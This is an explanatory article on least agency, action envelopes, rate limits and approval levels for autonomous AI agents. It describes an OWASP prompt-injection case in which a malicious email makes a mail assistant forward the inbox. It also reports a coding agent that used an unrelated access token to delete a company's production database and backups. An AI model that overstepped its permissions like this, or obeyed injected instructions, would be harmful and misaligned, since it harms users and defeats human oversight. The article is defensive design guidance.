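# Least agency, action envelopes and rate limits for autonomous AI agents

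## What least agency, action envelopes and rate limits mean

Least agency is a design rule under which an autonomous AI agent gets only the tools, permissions and freedom to act unsupervised that its task needs. An action envelope puts this rule in a form that software can check, by defining which actions the agent may carry out, what values each action may take and what conditions must hold. A rate limit caps how much the agent may change, or how many actions it may take, in a given time.

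The terms come from computer security and from control and safety engineering. Computer security has restricted the access of programs and users since the 1970s. Control and safety engineering has an even longer history of restricting what a human or automatic controller can do to a boiler, an aircraft or a reactor. Both fields assume that the person or system in control will sometimes be wrong.

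### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools or actuators, without a person directing each step. A tool is software the AI model can call, such as a function that sends an email. An actuator is a device that moves or heats something, such as a valve. Most current agents have a large language model (LLM) at the centre. These agents call the model repeatedly, and the output of earlier calls steers later ones, according to *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. The agent observes, chooses an action, calls a tool and observes again.

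An AI office assistant that circulates meeting minutes reads the transcript and attendee list, drafts a summary, calls the mail tool with the text and addresses, and reads the mail server's reply. If the server delivers the message but returns a timeout error, the assistant might assume that delivery failed and send the minutes again. If it then gets the same error, it might send them a third time.

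An agent managing a heated tank in a chemical plant goes through the same loop. It reads a temperature of 58 °C where the recipe calls for 60 °C, so it raises the setpoint, the target temperature that the tank's controller tries to hold by adjusting the heater. A large tank may take twenty minutes to warm up. If the agent checks the temperature every minute and raises the setpoint each time it sees no change, it will have ordered far too much heat before its first increase has any visible effect.

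Neither case involves an attacker, and no single step looks strange. The damage comes from repetition and from how much the agent could do each time.

### From least privilege to least agency

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers. Under one principle, least privilege, a program or user has only the access its task needs. For example, a program that prints payslips can read the salary file but cannot change it.

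The rule has worked well for people and ordinary software. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives two reasons why it is harder to apply to agents. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, and a review of the agent's own permissions can easily miss this. Agents can also act through one another, so what an agent can bring about depends partly on which other agents it can influence.

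Permissions also become outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from OWASP in which a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent makes the purchase on the old authorisation. OWASP's remedy is to check authorisation again at every action and to use permissions that expire and cover only one task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for permissions that change with the agent's current task.

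OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows "damaging actions to be performed in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" of a language model, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The cause may be a hallucination, which is a confident but false output, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. OWASP treats the two alike because the agent can do the same harm in either case.

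It traces that power to three root causes. An agent has excessive functionality when its tools can do more than the task needs, as when a tool chosen for reading documents can also delete them. It has excessive permissions when the systems behind the tools allow it to do more than the task needs, as when a component that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also insert and delete records. It has excessive autonomy when it takes high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming them.

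OWASP's worked example is an assistant that summarises incoming mail through a plugin that can also send it. A malicious email causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any of three changes would have stopped the theft: a plugin with no send function, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user presses "send" on every message. The mail service enforces the read-only login, so that limit still holds if someone later swaps the plugin for one with more features.

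Excessive agency has risen in OWASP's rankings of risks for LLM applications. It was eighth in the first list, as *LLM08*, with the same three root causes, and sixth in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition it is third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Pomaranski, in *Excessive agency vs. least agency*, links the rise to the growing number of systems in which agents can act. That is plausible, though the rankings don't show how many incidents occurred.

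The term "least agency" belongs to a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released on 10 December 2025 after consulting more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, three of its leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency, but they felt that agents needed deeper treatment.

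Accounts of least agency differ in emphasis. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) defines it as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". *Parallax* (2026), a paper on agent security, adds that an agent should earn its autonomy rather than receive it by default. Pomaranski also takes the principle to mean that designers should avoid autonomy where it adds no value, which in some cases will mean not using an agent at all.

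Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, took up the term in a guide to "zero trust" for agents. Zero trust is the security practice of checking every request, including those from inside the organisation. Anthropic's announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), explains that the guide goes beyond access because traditional access controls do not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Pomaranski and the news site ForkLog both report that the guide describes least agency in terms of what each tool can do, how often and where. "How often" is the most important addition because it brings rate limits under the principle. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives the shortest version in *Zero risk isn't the job*: "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task".

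Usage is not settled on whether "least agency" is a new rule or a new name for least privilege. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) counts the scope of an agent's actions as part of least privilege, and the Singapore Consensus lists rate limits among the ways to implement it. The label matters little, but a typical permission records only that an agent may send mail, not to whom, how many times or with whose approval. Somebody has to write those terms down, and the term "least agency" is a reminder to do it.

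### Access, agency and autonomy

Suppose the minutes assistant has permission to send email from a company account. Its access is what its credentials allow it to reach. The same access could let it send one set of minutes to eight attendees or ten thousand messages to everyone in the address book. Its agency is which of these it can actually do, and depends on the recipients, number of messages and attachments that the mail tool accepts. Its autonomy depends on who has to agree before it acts. It may send the minutes immediately or leave them in the drafts folder until a person has read them.

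Pomaranski uses a similar case and observes that least privilege does not prevent the mass mailing, because the agent has permission to send. OWASP's "excessive agency" is broader than this narrow sense of agency and covers excesses of all three.

Access, agency and autonomy can vary separately. An agent that can read every mailbox in a company but change nothing has wide access and little agency. If an agent can post to only one channel, but can do so at any hour without asking, it has narrow access and full autonomy.

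An agent can also start doing more without being given more access. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff with security incidents. It reads production logs, opens and runs a Slack channel for each incident, and drafts the report afterwards; it cannot edit, delete or change permissions. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 but kept the same tools, permissions and prompts. Soon afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the cause in the logs before the responsible human arrived. It then used Slack to ask a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. The second agent wrote one, and a person reviewed it before it went into production.

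Clinton takes the episode as evidence that the controls worked, and the outcome was harmless. But before the agent went into service, the worst outcome Anthropic's reviewers could think of was a few mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel, with no code changes. In this mild case of one agent acting through another, the human review that kept the fix in check was part of the second agent's workflow, and the first agent's permissions did not guarantee it.

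### Three kinds of limit

A designer can limit which actions the agent may take, which states the system may enter, and how fast the agent may change things. The values below are invented examples of each kind of limit for the two agents.

| Limit on | Minutes assistant | Tank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | May send mail to the meeting's attendees; may not forward or delete | May write setpoints from 50 to 70 °C; may not touch the drain valve or the alarms |
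| States | No attendee has more than one copy of the same minutes | The contents stay between 50 and 70 °C |
| Speed | One message every three minutes | One change of at most 1 °C every half hour |

The first two entries for the tank differ in that the action limit restricts the setpoints the agent can write, while the state limit restricts the temperature the tank's contents can reach. A chemical reaction that gives off heat can push the contents past 70 °C even if every setpoint the agent wrote was within its range.

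A temperature band is not enough on its own either, because each kind of limit prevents failures that the others allow. Engineers use the term "safe set" for the acceptable states from which the system can still be kept acceptable. A tank at 69 °C and heating fast may be inside the band but already impossible to keep there. Slowing the agent down helps, because the heat it has ordered has time to show up on the thermometer before it orders more. But a rate limit alone doesn't stop a slow, sustained error. At 1 °C every half hour, the agent can still move the setpoint by 20 °C in ten hours.

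### Less likely or less harmful

Safety engineering separates measures that make errors less likely, such as driving lessons, from measures that make them less harmful, such as seat belts. For AI agents, better models, clearer instructions and filters against prompt injection reduce the number of errors. Limits on actions, states and speed reduce the harm from errors without making them less frequent.

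OWASP draws the line slightly differently. It lists cuts to functions, permissions and autonomy as ways to prevent excessive agency, and says rate limits and monitoring only limit the damage. Sotiropoulos (2026) makes a similar split in *Agentic Security*, listing strict tool scopes under prevention and calling throttles and rate limits "blast-radius controls", where the blast radius is how far the damage from one failure can spread. The difference is not a real conflict, because OWASP's preventive measures remove surplus power and the model can still make the mistake. A mail summariser with a read-only login can still follow instructions in a malicious email and try to forward the inbox, but the mail service will block the attempt. If the summariser had only a rate limit, some of the messages would get out.

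All of this assumes that the limits hold even when the agent is mistaken or misaligned, as OpenAI asks of authorisation controls in its guidance for companies. An instruction in the agent's prompt cannot meet that standard, so the checks need an enforcement layer, a component that the agent cannot change and that sits between the agent and the system.

Limits make agents less useful, though people disagree about how much. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that bounded autonomy contains the damage but makes agents less adaptable. Pomaranski, whose employer ThreatLocker sells such controls, argues that a well-scoped agent loses only capabilities its task never used. That is true when someone can list the task's needs in advance. But the incident agent's request for a code fix was useful, and probably nobody would have listed it.

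### Stopping an agent

Some further terms from safety engineering concern what happens once an error is under way.

A safe state is one that an operator or a protective device can put the system into when control is lost or in doubt, and that the system can stay in. For the tank, this might be a state with the heater off and the cooling on. For the minutes assistant, the mail queue is on hold and every draft is kept. Some systems can't reach a safe state quickly. Switching off an aircraft's engines in flight, for example, does not make it safe.

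An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds, whatever the controller commands. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open, whatever buttons someone presses. An interlock on the tank could keep the heater off whenever the stirrer has stopped.

How well a rate limit contains an error depends on response time, which runs from the start of the error until someone, or some device, has noticed it, decided what to do and stopped the agent. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, and he considers days far too slow for agents. An agent limited to one message every three minutes can send ten messages during an error that lasts half an hour, and more than 32,000 if the error lasts 67 days.

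## Working out how much damage an error can do before it is stopped

Multiplying an agent's rate limit by the response time gives a ceiling on how much an error can change before the agent is stopped. This ceiling is the starting point for choosing how fast an agent may act, but it fails for some kinds of harm, including the worst, so a designer needs to know which actions it covers.

### The exposure formula

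Suppose an agent closes customer accounts for an online service that cannot reopen them. Work arrives in batches, so the company allows the agent to close up to 20 accounts at once after a quiet spell (the burst size, s) and two a minute beyond that (the sustained rate, r). The response time, T, is 45 minutes. Perhaps 30 of those pass before a customer complains, ten while someone works out that the agent is at fault, and five while an administrator revokes its access.

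If the agent starts closing the wrong accounts after a quiet spell, it can close 20 immediately and two more in each of the next 45 minutes. In general, an error changes at most

s + rT

units before someone stops it. Here that comes to 20 + 2 × 45 = 110 accounts. This is a ceiling and not a forecast. If only one closure in ten is wrong, the company loses about 11 accounts. But a fault such as a reversed filter, which selects the active customers in place of the dormant ones, makes every closure wrong.

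Designers usually need the calculation the other way round. If M is the largest loss the company can tolerate, then s + rT must not exceed M, and so

r ≤ (M − s)/T.

To limit the loss to 50 accounts, the rate can be at most (50 − 20)/45 accounts per minute, which is 40 an hour, a third of the original rate. Reducing the burst to five would let the agent close 60 an hour. If the burst alone exceeds M, no rate limit can keep the loss within M.

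Halving the response time to 22.5 minutes cuts the original loss from 110 accounts to 65. The loss falls by less than half because the burst is over before anyone can react. With a tolerable loss of 50 accounts, the faster response allows 80 closures an hour instead of 40. So a company that finds its rate limit too tight can raise it by improving its monitoring. To close 100 accounts an hour, for example, it has to be able to stop the agent within 18 minutes.

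The calculation should use the response time for the worst hour of the week. If the error starts at 2 a.m. and nobody looks until 8, the agent closes 740 accounts at the original rate and still closes 260 at 40 an hour. People also leave some agents alone for long stretches during the day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. If a user looks only when the agent stops, an error at the start of a 45-minute stretch runs for 45 minutes before anyone notices it.

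Ten agents with the same fault can close 1,100 accounts in 45 minutes. Limiting each agent to 40 closures an hour would still allow 500 in that time. To keep the total to 50, the company can allow each agent only five closures, which no hourly rate can ensure if each agent can close 20 accounts in a burst. Reducing the burst limit to two would allow a rate of four closures an hour per agent. A single cap shared by all ten agents avoids splitting the allowance into such small amounts.

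Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are likely to share faults. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, treats the shared model as a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. Suppose each of the ten agents has a one per cent chance of failing on any given day. The expected loss is 11 accounts a day whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, the loss on a bad day is nearly always 110 accounts, and all ten agents practically never fail together. If they are shared, the loss is 1,100 accounts on one day in a hundred.

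### Where the formula fails

The formula gives a number of actions. That number measures the loss only if every action does about the same harm, the harm ends when the agent stops, and any single action is tolerable.

In trading, harm can grow faster than the number of shares bought. If every share a firm buys pushes the price up by a small amount k, the hundredth share costs about 100k more than the first, and n shares together cost about kn²/2 more than they would have at the opening price. Buying ten times as many shares therefore makes the extra cost a hundred times as large. When harm grows this way, the designer has to work out how many units add up to the tolerable loss and use that number as M.

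Effects can also continue after the agent is stopped. The contents of the heated tank, for example, may keep warming after the agent loses access to the setpoint.

The most serious weakness of rate limits is that they may not stop a single damaging action. An agent limited to one deletion a day can still delete a critical database. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on agents that operate web browsers, recommends rate limits against endless loops, but concedes that they "may not prevent a single high-impact action" and that strict limits can interfere with legitimate work.

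Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans. They express the expected harm from an agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. Rate limits and quick responses reduce only the blast radius. They also prove that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Review can intercept it in a system that holds each deletion until a person approves it. Without such a hold, their conclusion seems right, because detecting the deletion of the last copy of the data does not restore it.

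### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in ordinary trading software that did not involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight had written new code for it so customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power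 Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg after the change. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 89,000 trades a minute. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although Knight realised it on the positions it was left holding rather than evenly over the 45 minutes. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that nobody had ordered and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Its trading had also moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price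 moved by more than ten per cent.

Knight had chances to notice the error early. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block an order. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. This increased r, which the exposure formula assumes stays constant during the response.

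The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million per second, so at that pace a working limit would have tripped within a second. If the loss had shrunk in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $140,000. This figure is rough because the account also held positions from other sources, but even a large error would leave it far below the actual loss of $460 million.

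The law already required a limit of this kind. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that reject an order in any of these cases:

- The order would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold.
- Its price or size falls outside appropriate bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period.
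- It appears to duplicate another order.

The capital threshold is a cumulative limit, which caps the total change however small each step is. The bound on a single order is a step limit, and the bound over a short period is a rate limit. The rule lets the broker choose the figures but requires it to keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control.

It would have been hard to protect Knight with a rate limit alone. The loss averaged $115 a trade, so limiting it to $10 million over 45 minutes would have required a cap of about 1,900 trades a minute. The router normally handled about one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares and may well have needed a higher limit on a busy morning. A capital threshold and a check for duplicates can distinguish heavy trading from a malfunction because they test what the orders add up to and whether a customer's order is already complete.

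Knight did limit order prices to within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the open, as the 212 had. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the first brought under the rule (SEC 2013).

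### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

One command deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The data was stored with the hosting company Railway.

Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes the date Friday 24 April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the same date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

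By Crane's account, the agent was working in staging, the test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a delete command. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he did not know it could delete anything.

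The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's access. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the company had four levels of access and that this token had the widest, but he admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that a token in a file on the user's machine could delete the production database.

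Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion. At that point, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup to restore from, and its customers were missing every booking made since that backup. His claims about lost data are now out of date. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database by its own means and that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

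Crane is the only source for the nine seconds, the agent's task and the purpose of the token. He also quotes the explanation the model generated when he asked why it had made the deletion, which was that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because it is just more output from the model. The claim that the recovery was complete relies on Railway's account.

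In the exposure formula, this error has a count of one. Crane says he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast by most companies' standards, but the deletion had already finished. Even a limit of one deletion a month would have allowed it.

A delay before deletion would have helped. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so users could change their minds, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. A Railway employee confirmed the difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume, deleted on 13 April, and described API deletions as permanent. PocketOS got its data back, but no designer could have counted on that recovery. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the API. Its documentation also says that one of its commands for deleting files will not run when an AI agent calls it.

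A 48-hour recovery window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes before Monday morning. PocketOS noticed the deletion at once because its customers depended on the data. If the volume had held an archive that nobody opened until Monday, nobody would have noticed the loss in time.

### Sorting actions before setting limits

A designer has to know in advance whether an action is more like one of Knight's trades or the PocketOS deletion. That depends on how much harm one error can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how long it would go unnoticed.

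Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the earlier state |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent |
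| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a known limit |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it |

They call a change "restorable" only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent or its user already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition, because only Railway could restore the data. With hindsight it belongs under "hard to recover", but on the Friday evening nobody at PocketOS could have ruled out that it was irreversible.

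An undo function can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a second writer edited a different paragraph of a file after the agent's edit, and the experimenters then restored the copy saved before the agent began. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's edit, kept the later paragraph, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both edits touched the same line. Errors therefore tend to become harder to reverse over time, as other people build on them.

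The damage an action does depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. When the experimenters closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. They labelled 333 as having no effect, and 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, he approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible, though Claude did the rating and could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. If that is roughly right, an agent that makes a thousand calls takes about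 eight irreversible actions, few enough for a designer to treat them separately without slowing the rest.

An assessment should record size separately from reversibility and estimate it for the worst values the agent can use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) combines the two in a single scale of twelve classes, which run from reading data and drafting text up to moving funds, filing regulatory reports and creating further agents. A single scale is convenient, but this one puts a five-dollar payment above rewriting ten thousand internal case notes.

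The estimate should also include how long people take to notice an error, because this determines whether an undo function is useful. If they notice after an hour and can reverse the action for 30 days, the loss is mostly the work of reversing it. If they notice after 40 days, they can no longer reverse it. Errors that take longer to notice can also affect more records. If an agent changes customers' billing addresses at 40 an hour, and a wrong address is discovered only when the next monthly bill goes to the wrong place, the agent could change 28,800 addresses over 30 days, although the same hourly rate kept the account closures to 50.

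The table below sorts five actions in this way, with invented figures except for Railway's 48 hours.

| Action | Worst harm from one error | Undo | Time to notice | What contains the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send minutes to attendees | A duplicate message | None | Minutes | A rate limit |
| Send minutes to an outside address | A leaked business plan | None | Possibly never | No access to outside addresses |
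| Close an account that the company keeps for 30 days | A customer locked out for an hour | Reopen it | 45 minutes | A rate limit from the formula |
| Change a billing address | A bill to the wrong house | Restore the old address | Up to a month | A daily check, or a cumulative limit |
| Delete a database | The company's records | Within 48 hours, if the host delays deletion | Minutes to days | Approval beforehand, and a longer delay |

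The two rows about minutes differ only in the address, so each entry has to state the values as well as the action. "Delete a volume" would need one row for test data and another for production data. If the software that checks the agent's commands cannot distinguish test volumes from production volumes, every deletion belongs in the production row.

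## Deciding how much the agent may do on its own

Once a designer has sorted the possible actions by harm and reversibility, someone has to assign each one to a fixed script, an agent acting alone, an agent that needs approval first, or a person. Approval is the obvious safeguard for dangerous actions, but it only works if the approver keeps reading the requests.

### Whether the task needs an agent

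An agent is worth its risks when the steps of a task can't be written down in advance. When they can, a script will carry them out the same way every time. Many tasks contain both kinds of work. The minutes assistant needs a language model to turn a transcript into a summary, but not to send the result. A script can take the attendee list from the calendar, pass the transcript to the model and mail the summary once to each address, so the model has no mail tool to misuse.

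Scripts can fail badly too, as Knight Capital's router did, but people can read and test fixed steps before using them.

Government agencies also recommend looking for simpler solutions first. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They suggest that an organisation with a repetitive task consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping the task if it has little value.

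The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partners give similar advice for operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), they tell operators to check whether an established technology meets the need before trying a new AI system. In their fictional example, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It first writes down its targets, including 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. It can then compare an AI system with a conventional one against these targets.

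### What government agencies advise

The 2026 guidance says that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But it also explains how to handle high-impact actions, which an agent should never take without a person's prior approval. The two are consistent if a low-risk task can occasionally require a high-impact action. For example, a help-desk agent that mostly answers questions may encounter a problem that only a system reset would fix.

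ASD's ACSC and its partners say that resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records all need a human checkpoint. They also want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since the logs are the evidence of what the agent did. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges at all.

Under this guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. This matters because the error that makes an action dangerous can also make approval look unnecessary to the agent. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy will probably conclude that it can delete the database without asking.

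For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept agreement among several agents in place of a person's approval. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well. Agreement among agents is a weaker check if they run on the same model and share its faults.

The OT guidance is stricter. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own and can give operators false information. It therefore says that systems such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT ...", where "safety" means physical safety. This is not quite a ban, and the guidance is voluntary.

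The tank agent's choice between 60 °C and 61 °C is arguably a production decision, as long as separate devices protect the tank across the whole permitted range. Deciding whether to ignore a high-temperature alarm, or to restart the heater after a protective device has shut it off, is a safety decision.

Another recommendation, to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, makes even the production decision doubtful. CISA and its partners point out that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They describe LLMs as typically working in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models work closer to the equipment. On a cautious reading, the tank agent would propose setpoints and an operator would enter them. At one change every half hour, the operator would make at most 16 decisions in an eight-hour shift. The operator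 must also stay competent to judge the proposals, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to run a plant manually.

### From reading to acting alone

A designer can give an agent one of four levels of autonomy for each action. The agent may only read the relevant data, propose the action, carry it out after approval, or carry it out on its own.

An agent that only proposes actions needs different credentials from one that acts after approval, even though the two look alike to the person who clicks "yes". If the agent only proposes a refund, a member of staff makes the payment from their own account, so the agent needs no access to the payment system. An agent that makes the payment itself after approval has that access all the time, and a fault in the approval step could let it pay without asking.

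The best-known scale of this kind, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels, each describing the user's role. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, illustrates the levels with an agent that helps write a research report.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works | In the research report |
|---|---|---|---|
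| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and decides | Suggests search terms and summarises pages the user opens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time | Summarises papers while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Asks which areas of the literature to explore |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs approval | Asks for a login, or for a yes to the report's format |
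| 5 | Observer | Works without input, and the user can only watch or switch it off | Delivers the finished report |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent can work at level 1, while a simple one that only calls a calculator can run unsupervised. They see a case for level 5 when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or when user intervention would make the result worse.

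They also propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone and then add human help until it succeeds often enough. This test measures only how much help the agent needs to finish, so an agent that finishes every task unaided is rated level 5 even if it deletes something important along the way.

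The paper also points out that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone.

One level of autonomy for the whole agent is usually too coarse, because the same agent may read files, edit them and start expensive jobs. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that sets a rule for each type of action. By default, its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project directories without asking. They need confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a workflow (a set of computing jobs). The rule about other directories, which came from experience using the system, guards against an agent changing its own permissions by editing its configuration file or the file of commands that runs when a user opens a terminal.

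Rules of this kind will never mention every action, so the order in which software applies them matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern that checks prohibitions first, then the list of actions the agent may take alone, and sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody foresaw. Checking prohibitions first prevents a broad permission, such as "may edit files", from overriding a narrow ban on editing the logs.

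### The delegation envelope, with a refund agent

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, set the limit more formally with a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an organisation has authorised in advance. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. Outside it, the agent either escalates to someone with authority or does nothing.

An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions: it is what the user asked for, it rests on acceptable evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the agent has the authority to take it. Software often can't be certain of all four, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. The agent may act alone if

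Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Their own example is an agent that rebooks business trips, with a cap of 200 on the extra fare. They leave the choice of α open.

Suppose an online shop wants to set α for an agent that handles refunds. A supervisor needs five minutes to check a request, which costs the shop $2, and for now assume that the supervisor catches every invalid one. If the agent pays a refund of L dollars alone, and the probability that the refund is valid is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Acting alone is cheaper than asking if this is no more than $2, and so the agent needs

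p ≥ 1 − 2/L.

| Refund | Confidence needed to pay without asking |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80% |
| $40 | 95% |
| $200 | 99% |
| $1,000 | 99.8% |

If the agent is 99 per cent sure of each of the four conditions, and the conditions are independent, it is only about 96 per cent sure of all four together. That is enough for a refund of up to about $50. The shop might then choose these rules:

| Request | What the agent does |
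|---|---|
| $30 for a parcel that the courier has recorded as lost | Pays |
| $30, but the customer may want a replacement instead | Asks the customer |
| $120 for a damaged kettle | Prepares the refund and asks a supervisor |
| $900 for a laptop | Hands the case to a member of staff |
| $30 to a card other than the one that paid | Declines and hands the case over |

The shop also has to check that the agent really is right 96 per cent of the time, because a language model's stated confidence is weak evidence. If staff check about 75 of the agent's decisions and find no errors, the shop can be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below four per cent. For the 99.8 per cent needed for a $1,000 refund, they would have to check about 1,500 decisions and find no errors. It is therefore hard to show that an agent meets a high threshold, and a fixed cap is simpler.

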